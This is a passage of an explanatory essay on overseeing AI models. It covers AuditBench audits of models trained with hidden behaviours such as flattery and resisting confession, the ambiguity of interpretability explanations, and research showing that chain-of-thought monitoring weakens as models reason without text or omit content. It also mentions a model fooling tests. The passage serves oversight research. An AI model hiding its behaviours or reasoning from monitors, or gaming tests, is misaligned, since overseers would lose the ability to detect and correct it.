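| Supplying the first words of the answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Shifting internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals, but they required more than an ordinary chat window and worked well only when another AI model wrote many different prompts for them. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the investigator never used it.

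This is weaker evidence for the behaviorist than it first appears, because every hidden behavior in AuditBench shows up in the model's outputs if someone asks the right question. The benchmark therefore doesn't include failures that appear only under conditions an auditor can't create. The investigator also knew there was something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training they used may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make these models easier to audit than ones that develop a problem gradually.

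Internal tools did help with some models. Some versions were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one group of these, the investigator found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It found the behavior in 8 of 16 runs with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognizable features, because some of those features related to AI governance and led it to ask about policy. With two of the tools that used only outputs, it found the behavior in 15 runs. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped, but having the model predict users' messages revealed the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to try next.

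The regulation example also partly answers davidad. The investigator used the internal clue to decide where to look, but confirmed the failure from the model's answers. Any model with the same outputs would have given the same answers, however it encoded them. A failure confirmed this way doesn't depend on the encoding, but whether an internal clue appears does, so the absence of a clue is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

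Audit success depended heavily on how the models were trained. The easiest models to audit had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on average across the tools. The hardest had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on those models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group future models will resemble, so an auditing tool that works on one kind of model may give false confidence about another.

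Developers have started to combine methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke failures, and explains the limitations of each.

### Several explanations for one network

Looking inside a network doesn't always settle how it works. Suppose a network reads two sensors and sounds an alarm when exactly one of them is on. Its first neuron outputs 1 if at least one sensor is on, and its second outputs 1 if both are. The alarm signal is the first neuron's output minus the second's.

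| Sensors on | First neuron | Second neuron | Alarm signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that the network makes two checks and subtracts the results. Another is that it counts the active sensors, stores the count as the sum of its two neurons, and sounds the alarm when the count is 1. Both explanations fit every row and correctly predict what happens if a researcher copies both neurons' values from one case into another.

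The two explanations make different predictions only if someone forces the first neuron to 0 while the second is 1, a state no input can produce. The subtraction explanation then correctly predicts a signal of −1, while the counting explanation predicts 1. Anyone who wants to know when the alarm sounds can treat the explanations as equivalent, but someone who plans to delete the first neuron can't, because deleting it produces this state when both sensors are on.

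Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that this kind of ambiguity is common in small networks, where many different explanations can meet the usual standards. Sutter and colleagues proved the same year that, under mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use arbitrarily complicated rules to map the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps. A good match is therefore weak evidence about how the network works unless the rules are simple.

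As with reward functions, an explanation of a model doesn't have to be unique to be useful. But if some of the explanations that fit the model predict that it will lie in untested situations, the overseer needs an experiment that distinguishes them from the rest, such as changing a part of the network that the explanations describe differently.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Overseers can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. It can distinguish models with the same final output, such as two that submit the same code after one writes about fixing the program and the other about fooling the tests. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (July 2025), describes this as a promising but imperfect opportunity for oversight that later development might destroy.

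The method works only if models need to write down the reasoning that matters and have limited control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models were still poor at controlling their written reasoning. But by December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), had found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

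One of these properties is the need to write out reasoning. AISI's researchers gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any steps. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. For tasks within that range, two models could reason quite differently and produce the same text, or none.

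Newer models were also better at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, although they still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI measured this only under explicit instructions and did not report how often models omit relevant reasoning in ordinary use. A clean chain of thought is still some evidence that nothing is wrong, but it becomes weaker evidence as models become able to do the same work without writing out their reasoning.

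The trend probably won't reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as their pretraining improves. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they still expect the chain of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.
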